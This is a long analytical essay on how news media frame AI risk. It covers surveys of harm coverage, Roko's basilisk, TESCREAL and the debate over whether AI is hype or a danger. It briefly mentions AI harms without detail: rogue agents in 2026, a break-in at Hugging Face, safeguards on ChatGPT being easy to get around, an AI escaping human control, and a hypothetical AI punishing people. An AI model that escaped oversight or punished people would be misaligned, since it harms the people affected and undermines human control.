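*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest survey of the subject, covering 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Only about 38% reported a negative impact of AI. Societal risks made up 50.6% of the coverage of harms. Existential risks made up 7.24%, behind legal, content safety and cognitive risks and ahead of only environmental risks.

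The same researchers' seven-category study covers six countries over the same period. For four of the categories, the table shows what percentage of each country's articles about harms mentioned that category. An article could count in more than one category.

| Harm | South Africa | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 44.6 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
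| Malicious use | 32.5 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Misinformation | 18.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

Economic and environmental harm got the most coverage in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use got the most in the other four countries. The category of overreliance on AI and loss of human agency got the least overall, at 9.3% of articles. This danger grows if AI is less reliable than people think, so readers may rarely come across the idea that weak AI can be dangerous.

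The researchers found 178,172 articles but could collect only 31,252 because of paywalls and missing pages. The results therefore describe free news better than they describe subscription newspapers.

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets also mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1% against 24.9%) but economic and environmental harm less often (25.7% against 36.7%). The sample included only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets. Centre-right outlets mentioned economic and environmental harm most often (40.2%), so coverage of these harms doesn't change steadily from left to right.

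Right-wing and left-wing outlets often meant opposite things by the same harm, and each connected AI to arguments it was already having. For right-wing outlets, misuse included the government making AI "woke", and discrimination included Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories and that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour.

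The seventh category covers the safety and failures of AI systems. Left-wing outlets tended to write about AI's weaknesses, such as how easily people can get around ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity. A reader could accept one of these claims and reject the other, but the category groups them as the same risk. These descriptions come from examples chosen by the researchers, who didn't count how often each side made each claim.

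### Method, mind and morality

Anthis and colleagues studied how people make sense of AI by building topic models from 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, from 2018 onward. They also did 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

One paper concluded that arguments about AI revolve around three questions. The first, method, is whether to build AI from rules written by experts or let it learn from large amounts of data. The second, mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, morality, is mostly about whether to slow down or speed up AI development.

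People's answers to one question were often linked to their answers to another. Supporters of learning from data associated it with rapid progress, while opponents associated it with bias in the data and possible existential risk. One interviewee, Raymond, argued that AI that is only a tool can't refuse to help someone evil, so people should want AI smart enough to refuse. Another, Deepak, criticised both AI's use of resources and the power of a few companies as colonialism, comparing them to Britain's destruction of the Indian textile industry.

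Anthis and colleagues also describe how people may remember only part of a message. For example, someone may warn that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate the industry. If listeners remember only the first claim, the warning may excite investors and speed up the development it was meant to slow.

Sergio, an interviewee, expressed two of the doubts that often go together. He called the idea of AI as a coworker "a marketing ploy". When people use words like "catastrophic", he said, "I switch off completely". He didn't say that one doubt had led to the other, and he may just dislike big claims of any kind.

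The study shows that people who know the field well still simplify it by joining separate questions. When the interviewees discussed moral issues, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, and seldom both. They had signed up for AI events on LinkedIn, so the findings can't be assumed to apply to newspaper readers. The study also didn't measure whether frames change what anyone believes.

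### How a news story ties claims together

Journalists can begin to group claims about AI when they choose whom to quote. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space and that journalists favoured industry experts over academics. A few reporters also write a large share of the news. In another sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets, Cade Metz had written more than 200. If the same few people explain what AI can do, which jobs it will destroy and whether it could kill everyone, readers who stop trusting one of them have some reason to doubt all three claims.

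One person can also come to represent claims that other people made. In 2023 the *Guardian* asked five people how AI might destroy the world. One thought the harm AI already does is itself a catastrophe, and another worried most about someone using AI to wreak havoc. The headline quoted a third, Eliezer Yudkowsky, saying "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second". A reader who found this absurd could easily have skipped the article, which also discussed misuse and present harms.

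Stories with two sides group more claims together. The *Guardian* article had a companion piece on the best that could happen, and in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains that the press offers only a choice between utopia and doom. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) makes a similar objection in its title, and one of the articles it cites is called "Two warring visions of AI". Neither side of such a story fits a doctor who thinks AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, or an investor who expects AI to transform medicine but thinks the shares are overpriced.

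Headlines and pictures can add claims. Weiss-Blatt quotes a headline in which "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rise up and make humans extinct. The headline combines at least four claims: that AI will surpass people, that it will be malicious, that it will have a body, and that it will kill everyone. Few researchers who worry about losing control of AI think it needs malice or a body to be dangerous, but a reader who laughs at the evil robots may dismiss the other claims too. Such images are common enough for topic models to detect. Anthis and colleagues found separate topics for science-fiction films, science-fiction books and dystopia.

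A lot of coverage doesn't group claims about AI together. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, studied 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. Most described a single event or product without discussing wider consequences. A story about one hospital's new chatbot contains few other claims for readers to connect with it.

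### The complaint that the press inflates the danger

Weiss-Blatt calls the 2023 coverage of AI "mass hysteria". That June, *Time* magazine's cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. In a British study from early that year, only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes the tone of the coverage to competition for readers. A *Guardian* journalist who wrote a best-case and a worst-case article about AI said the worst-case one had attracted five times as many readers.

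Other critics call this sort of alarm a "technopanic", by analogy with earlier scares about new technologies. Their complaint has some support. Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage of AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. Coverage rose tenfold, and journalists associated AI more with danger. The tenfold figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones. Their data also stop on 31 May 2023, one day after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

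The larger studies don't support the claim that doom dominated the news. In the 27-country sample, most articles reported no harm, and existential risks made up about 7% of the harm reported in the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that discussion of language models in health was mostly positive and became more so between late 2022 and late 2024. The risks people mentioned were mostly about wrong information. Health is a favourable case, though, because the press has long covered AI more positively in medicine than in most other areas. The 13% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the other 87% of headlines could be neutral or about students cheating.

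Both sides could be right if alarming articles get more readers. Suppose 7% of articles about AI are about existential risk, and each attracts five times as many readers as other AI articles. They would then make up about 27% of everything people read about AI. The real figure could be much lower, because the *Guardian* compared worst cases with best cases rather than with ordinary news. Counting articles still understates the influence of a magazine cover that millions of people see.

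The word "inflates" also implies that there is a correct amount of coverage, but that amount depends on how likely the danger is, which a content study can't measure. Someone who accepts the 5% chance of disaster that AI researchers gave in 2023 may think 7% of the coverage of harms is too little, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will find any serious coverage excessive. All these figures are from before the rogue agents of 2026, which gave journalists actual events to report.

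### A sect's belief or a sales pitch

People who take the danger seriously often have the opposite complaint, that journalists write about who believes in it rather than whether it is real. Some coverage portrays the believers as a sect. Two movements have done much to promote concern about AI: the rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Journalists have also written about the stranger ideas in these circles, such as Roko's basilisk. Other coverage portrays the warnings as a sales pitch or a diversion. In June 2023, for example, *The Atlantic* published Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism is a Decoy".

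Weiss-Blatt's essay argues that journalists who report a warning about AI should say who is making it and who pays for it, and that they rarely mention the two movements or their biggest funders. These are fair questions, but the essay also says that the scenarios are "riddled with holes" and that their validity "hardly matters" at this point, and it names the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried among the funders. His crimes have no bearing on whether people could control a superhuman AI. The essay also excuses the optimists from the same scrutiny on the grounds that they "build" while the other side tries to stop them, although many optimists own shares in AI companies.

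None of these content studies reports how often news stories treat existential risk as a sect's belief or as marketing, so neither complaint is supported by figures. Anthis and colleagues list dozens of topics from newspapers and Twitter, including tech leaders, venture capital and campaigns about existential risk, but none about effective altruism or the rationalists. Because the list is only a selection, it is slight evidence that articles about the movements were a small part of AI news up to mid-2024, as Weiss-Blatt says. This would be easy to check by counting how many articles on existential risk mention either movement, and how many of those also discuss the arguments.

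The idea that claims about AI are a sales pitch may do more to link doubt about one claim to doubt about another. Anthis and colleagues note that people can use the phrase "marketing ploy" to dismiss both hype and fearmongering about powerful AI, and that scandals such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that lied about its technology, make the phrase more convincing. A columnist who uses it can reject both the claim that AI is powerful and the claim that it is dangerous without giving a separate reason for either.

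### From the page to the reader

News coverage affects what people talk about. In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to run stories on agreed subjects, such as immigration and climate, in randomly chosen weeks. On the first day, social media posts about those subjects rose by about a fifth. The opinions in the posts also moved towards the stories' point of view, but only by about two percentage points. If AI news works the same way, it will draw attention to a danger more than it changes what people believe about it. The experiments with AI headlines also found fairly small changes in belief.

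Opinion polls are compatible with a larger effect, since Pew's main series jumped in 2023 just as coverage was growing rapidly, but the jump could have other causes. Little research connects what the news reports with what people think. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments, but only 3.2%, or about eight studies, analysed news.

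News coverage is an unreliable guide to public opinion. Up to late 2024, right-wing outlets were the ones whose stories about AI safety focused on extinction, but by September 2026, liberals worried more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. The coverage may have changed in between, or conservatives may have got their views elsewhere. Some of the right-wing articles may also have mentioned extinction to mock it.

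Entman pointed out in 1993 that the frame in a reader's mind may differ from the one in the text. Van Gorp adds that people who aren't absorbed in a story may notice the frame itself instead of interpreting the story through it. One person who saw the *Time* cover may have become afraid of AI, while another may have decided that magazines will print anything to sell copies.

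## Roko's basilisk and the reputation of AI safety

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to build it. It appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, where most people who discussed it thought the argument was wrong. Critics still cite it as a reason not to listen to people who fear AI, some of whom worry that odd ideas like this one lose them public support. Nobody seems to have measured whether the basilisk did.

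### A deleted post

A LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010. Suppose people will one day build a powerful and benevolent AI that could save many lives. Every day of delay would then mean more lives lost. The AI might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who knew it could exist but didn't do enough to bring it about, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. People who foresaw this would have a reason to help build it now.

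The main flaw is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. By the time it exists, people will have either helped or not, and torturing them can't change that. Roko tried to solve this problem with an unorthodox theory of rational choice devised by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that theory, two agents who can predict each other very accurately may be able to make deals even if they live at different times. But nobody can predict a superintelligence in that much detail, and there is no point in threatening people who ignore threats as a policy.

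Roko's post argued against building the kind of benevolent AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, and didn't tell anyone to obey it. Other users mostly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments within hours, and banned the topic for five years. RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, acknowledges in its article *Roko's basilisk* that the deleted comments included extensive refutations. Deleting them therefore hid the best evidence of what the forum's members thought.

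A few months later, an anonymous RationalWiki editor described the banned idea and added, "Yes they really do believe that." Because LessWrong's members couldn't discuss the idea on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for years. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about it in *Slate*, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He claimed that at least some members believed everything the argument required, though the main evidence for this was the ban.

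RationalWiki's article later became more careful. By 2021, it said that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk, but that some members took the idea quite seriously.

### How many people believed it

A 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, conducted after the ban had ended, asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 72% said no, and 23% said it was correct but its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Only 5%, or 75 people, gave an unqualified yes. Eight of those said elsewhere in the survey that they didn't know what the argument was, and some of the others may have been joking.

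More people, about 21%, said they had felt some anxiety about it, although more than half of those added that they worried about everything. The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying. Of the 804 who gave an answer other than "I haven't", 88% chose an hour or less. Participants chose to take the survey, and people upset by the idea in 2010 may have left the forum by then, so these figures can't show how forum members felt when Yudkowsky deleted the post.

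A few people were badly affected. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had had terrible nightmares, and when Yudkowsky deleted the post, he wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a small group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. But people could be frightened by the argument without accepting it. RationalWiki's editors, who received emails from distressed readers, say that some people suffered even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

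### From the basilisk to AI risk

Critics' reasoning usually runs roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky banned the argument, so LessWrong's members must have believed it.
2. People who believe such things have poor judgement.
3. Their claims about AI are therefore unreliable.
4. So AI is not a serious danger.

The ban is fairly good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, but poor evidence of what anyone else did. In 2010 he wrote that Roko's post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so critics are right that he took some version of the idea seriously. He later said that he had never thought Roko's own version was correct, but had feared that somebody might find one that worked. Other members mostly disagreed with Roko in their comments.

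Believing the argument would be a reason to doubt someone's judgement, but discussing and rejecting it is not, since philosophers often examine absurd conclusions to find out what is wrong with the premises. It is fairer to criticise Yudkowsky's judgement, because the ban drew attention to the idea it was meant to suppress. He has called deleting the post "a huge mistake".

A reader who doubts Yudkowsky's judgement has reason to doubt other claims that rest on his word. In 2010 he and his institute were among the few prominent sources of warnings about superintelligence, so a reader who lost confidence in them had little other basis for judging the risk. By 2026 there was much more evidence, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which people can believe happened without trusting the forum LessWrong. However, some researchers who now warn about AI got their ideas from the forum, so their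 agreement with Yudkowsky is not fully independent.

RationalWiki makes a better argument, that LessWrong advocates almost all the premises behind the basilisk. If the premises imply the basilisk and the basilisk is nonsense, at least one premise must be false, but not necessarily the one that matters for AI risk. Suppose the basilisk depends on four unrelated premises, one of which is that people will build a superintelligent AI, and a reader gives each a probability of 70%. The probability that all four are true is then 24%. If the reader becomes certain that at least one is false, the probability of superintelligence should fall only from 70% to about 61%. RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions for the basilisk, and with twelve premises at 70% each, the fall would be less than one percentage point.

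The basilisk's other premises are easier to doubt than the claim that AI could be dangerous. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four that are almost unknown outside LessWrong. For example, the basilisk works only if people should care about a simulated copy's pain as if it were their own. An AI that escapes human control could be dangerous whether or not that is true.

The final step is to conclude that the danger isn't real because the people warning of it are unreliable. This fails for the same reason as arguing that a claim is false because the company making it gains from it.

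Critics still use the basilisk to cast doubt on other claims about AI risk. Carl Brown's essay *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* uses it to attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the grounds that the idea came from the website of one of the book's authors. Brown admits that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks it still shows that they attribute impossible powers to a superintelligence. Brown argues that human behaviour is chaotic, like the weather, so no machine could predict how humanity would respond to an attack.

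This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could reconstruct and simulate a particular dead person. It is weaker against the book's claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because winning doesn't require exact prediction. A chess program will almost certainly beat a beginner even though it can't predict each of the beginner's moves.

West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes Brown and goes further. It compares the basilisk to a vengeful God who sends people to hell, then concludes of the whole "AI movement" that "the rot and the absurdity run throughout". The post gives no other example, so readers have to judge a large and divided group by an argument that most of its first readers rejected.

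The comparison with religion has some basis, since a future judge that punishes people for failing to serve it resembles some ideas of God. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as "implicit religion", meaning a secular commitment that takes a religious form. The form of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, though. A seismologist's warning that a city will be destroyed may resemble a sermon, but it has to be based on measurements of the fault line.

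### Weirdness points

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously have their own theory of how one odd idea damages others. Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, suggested in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014) that listeners have a limited tolerance for a speaker's odd ideas. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to Yudkowsky's institute, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing. Asking for only one of these might work better.

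Social psychologists had already described something similar as "idiosyncrasy credits", which people earn by fitting in and spend by deviating. Wildeford also recommended separating the causes that effective altruists promote, so that doubt about one doesn't affect the rest. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, could say little about AI risk and leave the subject to others. In 2025, 80,000 Hours did nearly the opposite and made advanced AI its main focus.

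The post admits that the evidence for weirdness points isn't strong. Collins and colleagues found a small drop in belief after an implausible first claim, which offers some support, but their experiment involved strangers talking about medicine rather than a movement with a reputation.

The blogger Ozy Frantz objected that looking weird can attract people who are open to new ideas. Writers who spend years sounding conventional will gather a conventional audience, and when they finally argue that insect suffering matters, their readers may wonder what has happened to them. A shared odd belief can also make people more receptive, so a vegan effective altruist may find it easier than a meat-eating one to interest other vegans in effective altruism.

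Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, wrote in "The Economy of Weirdness" that being weird has advantages as well as disadvantages. The balance probably depends on who is listening and what the speaker wants from them. The basilisk may have put off conventional computer scientists while attracting people who enjoy strange arguments. That might help a forum looking for new members, but it would do more harm than good to an organisation that needs votes in Congress.

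### When extremists help moderates

Experiments on social movements suggest that an extreme group can sometimes make a moderate one more popular. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The moderate group's description didn't change, but people supported it more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

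This "radical flank effect" seems to contradict the idea of weirdness points, but in these experiments it came from radical tactics and not from a radical agenda. The basilisk is a strange idea, which makes it more like an agenda than a tactic, though it is strictly neither. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that the basilisk makes other warnings about AI look sensible by comparison.

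The effect also depends on people seeing two groups. People may think better of researchers who want safety tests if they know that the activists blocking an AI company's doors have nothing to do with them, but may blame the researchers for the blockade if they think everyone belongs to one movement. In earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movement whose members used them. Participants might also prefer the moderates without becoming more convinced that the danger is real.

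### TESCREAL

Some critics argue that the groups around AI really do belong together. Timnit Gebru, whose institute studies the harm AI does now, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements. Three are rationalism (the LessWrong community), effective altruism and longtermism. The other four are:

- **Transhumanism** aims to improve human beings through technology.
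- **Extropianism** is an optimistic form of transhumanism that developed around 1990.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superintelligent machines to transform the world.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines.

Gebru and Torres bundle these movements deliberately, and their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, gives several reasons. The movements have a common history, which they trace back to eugenics through people such as Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Many people have belonged to more than one of the movements. Yudkowsky, for example, took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. The movements also share a vision in which advanced AI brings either utopia or catastrophe, and their members and donors helped start or fund leading AI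 companies.

Gebru and Torres conclude that people who want to build artificial general intelligence and people who fear it are closer than they seem, because both groups think it will be enormously powerful. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that developers should build tools with specific purposes instead. They reject the story about extinction, but they believe the race to build such systems is already hurting people.

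The overlap in people and money is a good reason to check whether the movements' warnings are independent, and it supports Weiss-Blatt's demand that journalists report who pays for them.

The link to eugenics is much weaker evidence about whether the warnings are true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, were both eugenicists, but public opinion researchers still have good reason to use it. The history is more relevant to whose interests these movements neglect, one of Gebru and Torres's main concerns.

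Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label treats very different philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the label to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignores left-wing transhumanists. These critics all have some connection to the movements they defend, and *Asterisk* has ties to effective altruism, but their objection can easily be checked against examples. An effective altruist who funds mosquito nets may have no interest in space colonies or superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, worries about losing control of AI for reasons that don't depend on transhumanism.

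Both sides could be right, because the label may describe a network of founders and donors fairly well but still be a poor guide to what any one person in these movements believes. A survey could test how well it predicts individual beliefs by asking members of each movement about all seven sets of ideas. Even if people who accept one set strongly tend to accept the others, showing that one is wrong wouldn't show that the rest are.

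### The missing audience data

No published poll or experiment appears to show that the basilisk or the TESCREAL label reduced public belief in AI risk. Brown says the basilisk "sticks in people's heads and colors their ideas about AI thereafter", but offers no data. Brown also thinks it leaves people with the impression of an impossibly powerful AI, which would make them more afraid.

Most people have probably never heard of either. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that Wildeford co-founded, estimated in 2022 that only about 3% to 7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism. More people learned of it later that year, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, but TESCREAL, a seven-part acronym that includes effective altruism, is probably much less familiar.

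Fear of extinction also grew after Torres and Gebru began using the label publicly in 2023. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause nearly tripled between that year and 2026. The label didn't prevent this increase, though the figure might have risen further without it.

The damage may be greater among people who know the field. A computer scientist who first heard of AI risk through the *Slate* article might have avoided the subject for years, and an official who thinks of safety researchers as a sect might not invite them to a meeting. A national poll would not detect either effect, because there are too few such people to affect the totals.

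## The dispute over whether AI is hype or a danger

Writers have argued since 2024 about whether AI is mostly hype or a real danger, but many prominent sceptics think it is both. Their opponents suspect them, or at least their readers, of reasoning like this:

1. AI only predicts words.
2. It therefore can't do much.
3. Warnings about its power are therefore marketing.
4. Nobody therefore needs to do anything about it.

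Hardly anyone defends the whole chain in print, and each step after the first needs another premise.

### The missing premises

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has probably done more than anyone to spread the first claim. In slides from a recent talk, Bender (2026) restates an argument she first made with Alexander Koller in 2020. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model is trained to predict text, which contains only the forms, so the model can learn only patterns in them, however capable it is. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave such models the famous name "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The writer Cory Doctorow prefers "spicy autocomplete".

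Bender has written that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Because her claim is about meaning, no improvement in what the models can do would prove her wrong, but the claim also doesn't establish that they can do little. To conclude that, one must also assume that useful work requires understanding, and a program that writes working code without understanding it would be a counterexample.

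In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans made a similar point in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. Carbon dioxide warms the planet because of how it absorbs infrared radiation, even though its share of the atmosphere, 0.04%, sounds too small to matter. Likewise, "AI only predicts words" describes a mechanism but not how much it can do. The description is also out of date, because developers now train models on which answers people prefer and teach them to work through problems step by step.

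Gita Jackson replied in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that maths done billions of times is still only maths. That is true, but it doesn't settle what the maths can achieve. Jackson also cited AI's trouble with counting the letters in "strawberry", though people tend to infer too much from that error. Another critic, the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" in favour of "stochastic flocks" when discussing AI agents.

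Even if AI is weak, a warning about its power could be an honest mistake, so the third step needs evidence that the companies know better. Bender and Alex Hanna make that accusation in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which calls AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Kagan-Kans interviewed, describes an argument that many people find convincing: chief executives say their technology might destroy the world but build it anyway, so they must be "complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that".

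A third possibility is that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, writes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and adds that it matters a great deal when many others can build AI too. Someone who holds this view could fear AI and still build it, although the view is also convenient for someone who sells AI.

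The fourth step follows only if there is no evidence of danger besides company warnings. Even if every warning were an advertisement, people could still use AI to make deepfakes, and hospitals could still rely on software that records the wrong drug.

### Two camps or nine

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. Outside critics, who post on social networks and write newsletters, think AI "is fake and sucks". Inside critics, who build or study AI, think it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the inside critics.

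According to Newton, the first camp thinks that models that predict words can't become superintelligent, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, and that these limits are permanent. The camp therefore thinks technology companies will probably never earn back their investment. Newton thought critics rarely stated their final conclusion, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models will fail like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed.

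Newton associated this view with Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, but conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Newton's complaint was that Marcus's arguments were useful to people who did say so. This implies that an audience can hear a doubt about language models and conclude that AI will go away, although the speaker never said that. Newton may be right, but the essay contains no evidence about what Marcus's readers believe.

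Marcus answered the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the division into two camps a false dichotomy, because a stupid AI system can be dangerous. Propagandists can use a system that has no grasp of facts, and an army might let a system that makes things up choose its targets.

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, summed up his view in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* as "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured". He distinguishes two ways for a technology to go wrong. It can work as intended, but on such a large scale that the results surprise everyone, or institutions can come to depend on it while its flaws remain.

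His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that tells police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported worries about privacy that were based on the assumption that the system worked. In 2024 the newspaper reported an audit that found it was wasting officers' time. Karpf says that police forces spent millions on it, failed to solve crimes and harassed many Black people. Hype was part of the danger in this case, because ShotSpotter did harm as a result of governments believing the marketing.

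Paris Marx comes closer to the chain, accepting something like its first three steps but rejecting the fourth. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx calls artificial general intelligence little more than a science-fiction dream and argues that belief in superintelligence leads to regulation that suits the industry. But Marx thinks AI can "both suck and be dangerous", and wants journalists to challenge the companies much harder.

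Benjamin Riley, a self-described sceptic, sorts AI's critics into nine groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, one of which is Marcus by himself. For each of the other eight, Riley asks whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answers no for seven groups and "kind of" for the eighth, the commentators hostile to Silicon Valley. He points out that teachers who criticise AI can hardly think it is fake, because they worry that students will use it to avoid thinking. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only the journalist Ed Zitron and the website *Pivot to AI*, both from the eighth group.

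### A capability sceptic who warns of danger

Someone can doubt what AI can do and still worry about its dangers, as Marcus does. He doubts that making language models bigger will produce artificial general intelligence, or that the companies selling them have a sound business. He also thinks the models are already dangerous, because of deepfakes, propaganda and discrimination in jobs and housing.

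Despite his doubts, he thinks preparation should start now. In his first reply to Newton, he said he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". Even a 5% chance that he was wrong would be reason enough to prepare immediately. He also thinks the world needs a treaty on AI, and that treaties tend to take a decade. If artificial general intelligence is 15 years away, negotiations would have to start within about five years.

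In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus called Newton's concern about superintelligence legitimate and said that the best defence starts with a realistic view of how much time is left. He and Newton disagreed mainly about how fast AI was advancing.

Marcus shows that a person can combine these views, but he is one man who has thought about AI for decades and argues about it in public. He also isn't a typical believer in catastrophe, as Riley notes that he has played down the risk of extinction and stressed present harms. His example doesn't show whether his readers remember both his doubts and his warnings, or only the doubts.

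### The argument about the left

In 2026, Kagan-Kans repeated Newton's complaint, this time about left-wing writers. He quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which described AI as a calculator, a predictor of words, a plagiarist and a processor of patterns. In his view, these writers treat the question of what AI can do as settled, so they explain the trillions of dollars companies are investing in it as a con. He thought this left them little to do except wait for the bubble to burst.

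He also suggests that left-wing writers got their doubts from academics. In his account, many researchers who expected fast progress left universities for companies, which have more computing power, and those who stayed were more sceptical on average. If he is right, the writers may hold several doubts at once because they got them from the same people, much as Converse thought the public received its political opinions in packages.

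Kagan-Kans is less convincing when he calls it "practically Cubist" for critics to say that bosses are replacing workers with AI that can't do the work. A boss can dismiss a translator because of a sales pitch and find out a year later that the software is bad. Doctorow expects something like this to happen in many workplaces, and Karpf says it happened to the police forces that bought ShotSpotter.

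The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, citing local campaigns against data centres, popular state laws and the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which actors and screenwriters demanded limits on AI. Merchant argued that left-wing and liberal criticism drove much of this, although AI chief executives contributed by saying publicly that they planned to automate the world's jobs.

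Merchant and Kagan-Kans could both be right. Merchant's examples show that critics have turned the public against AI, while Kagan-Kans wants the left to plan for AI that is far more capable than today's, with ideas such as a universal basic income or a treaty to slow the race to superintelligence. A strike over film scripts is a success by Merchant's standard but mostly irrelevant to that planning. In the podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discussed Merchant's interviews with hundreds of workers affected by AI. Merchant sees a centuries-old power struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage over workers, and AI could give them that leverage even if it did the job badly.

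Jackson accepts the first three steps of the chain almost completely. In the *Aftermath* essay, Jackson argues that AI predicts text and can't reason, says that technology companies "will just say things" that help their profits, and quotes Merchant's view that the companies need hype before they sell shares to the public. Yet Jackson firmly opposes the industry, arguing that it exploits workers. In *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, Jutel (2026) similarly calls the industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources", which is a reason to oppose it even if AI achieves nothing. The fourth step therefore depends on which danger people have in mind. Jackson's doubts are compatible with strong action on pay and working conditions and none on loss of control.

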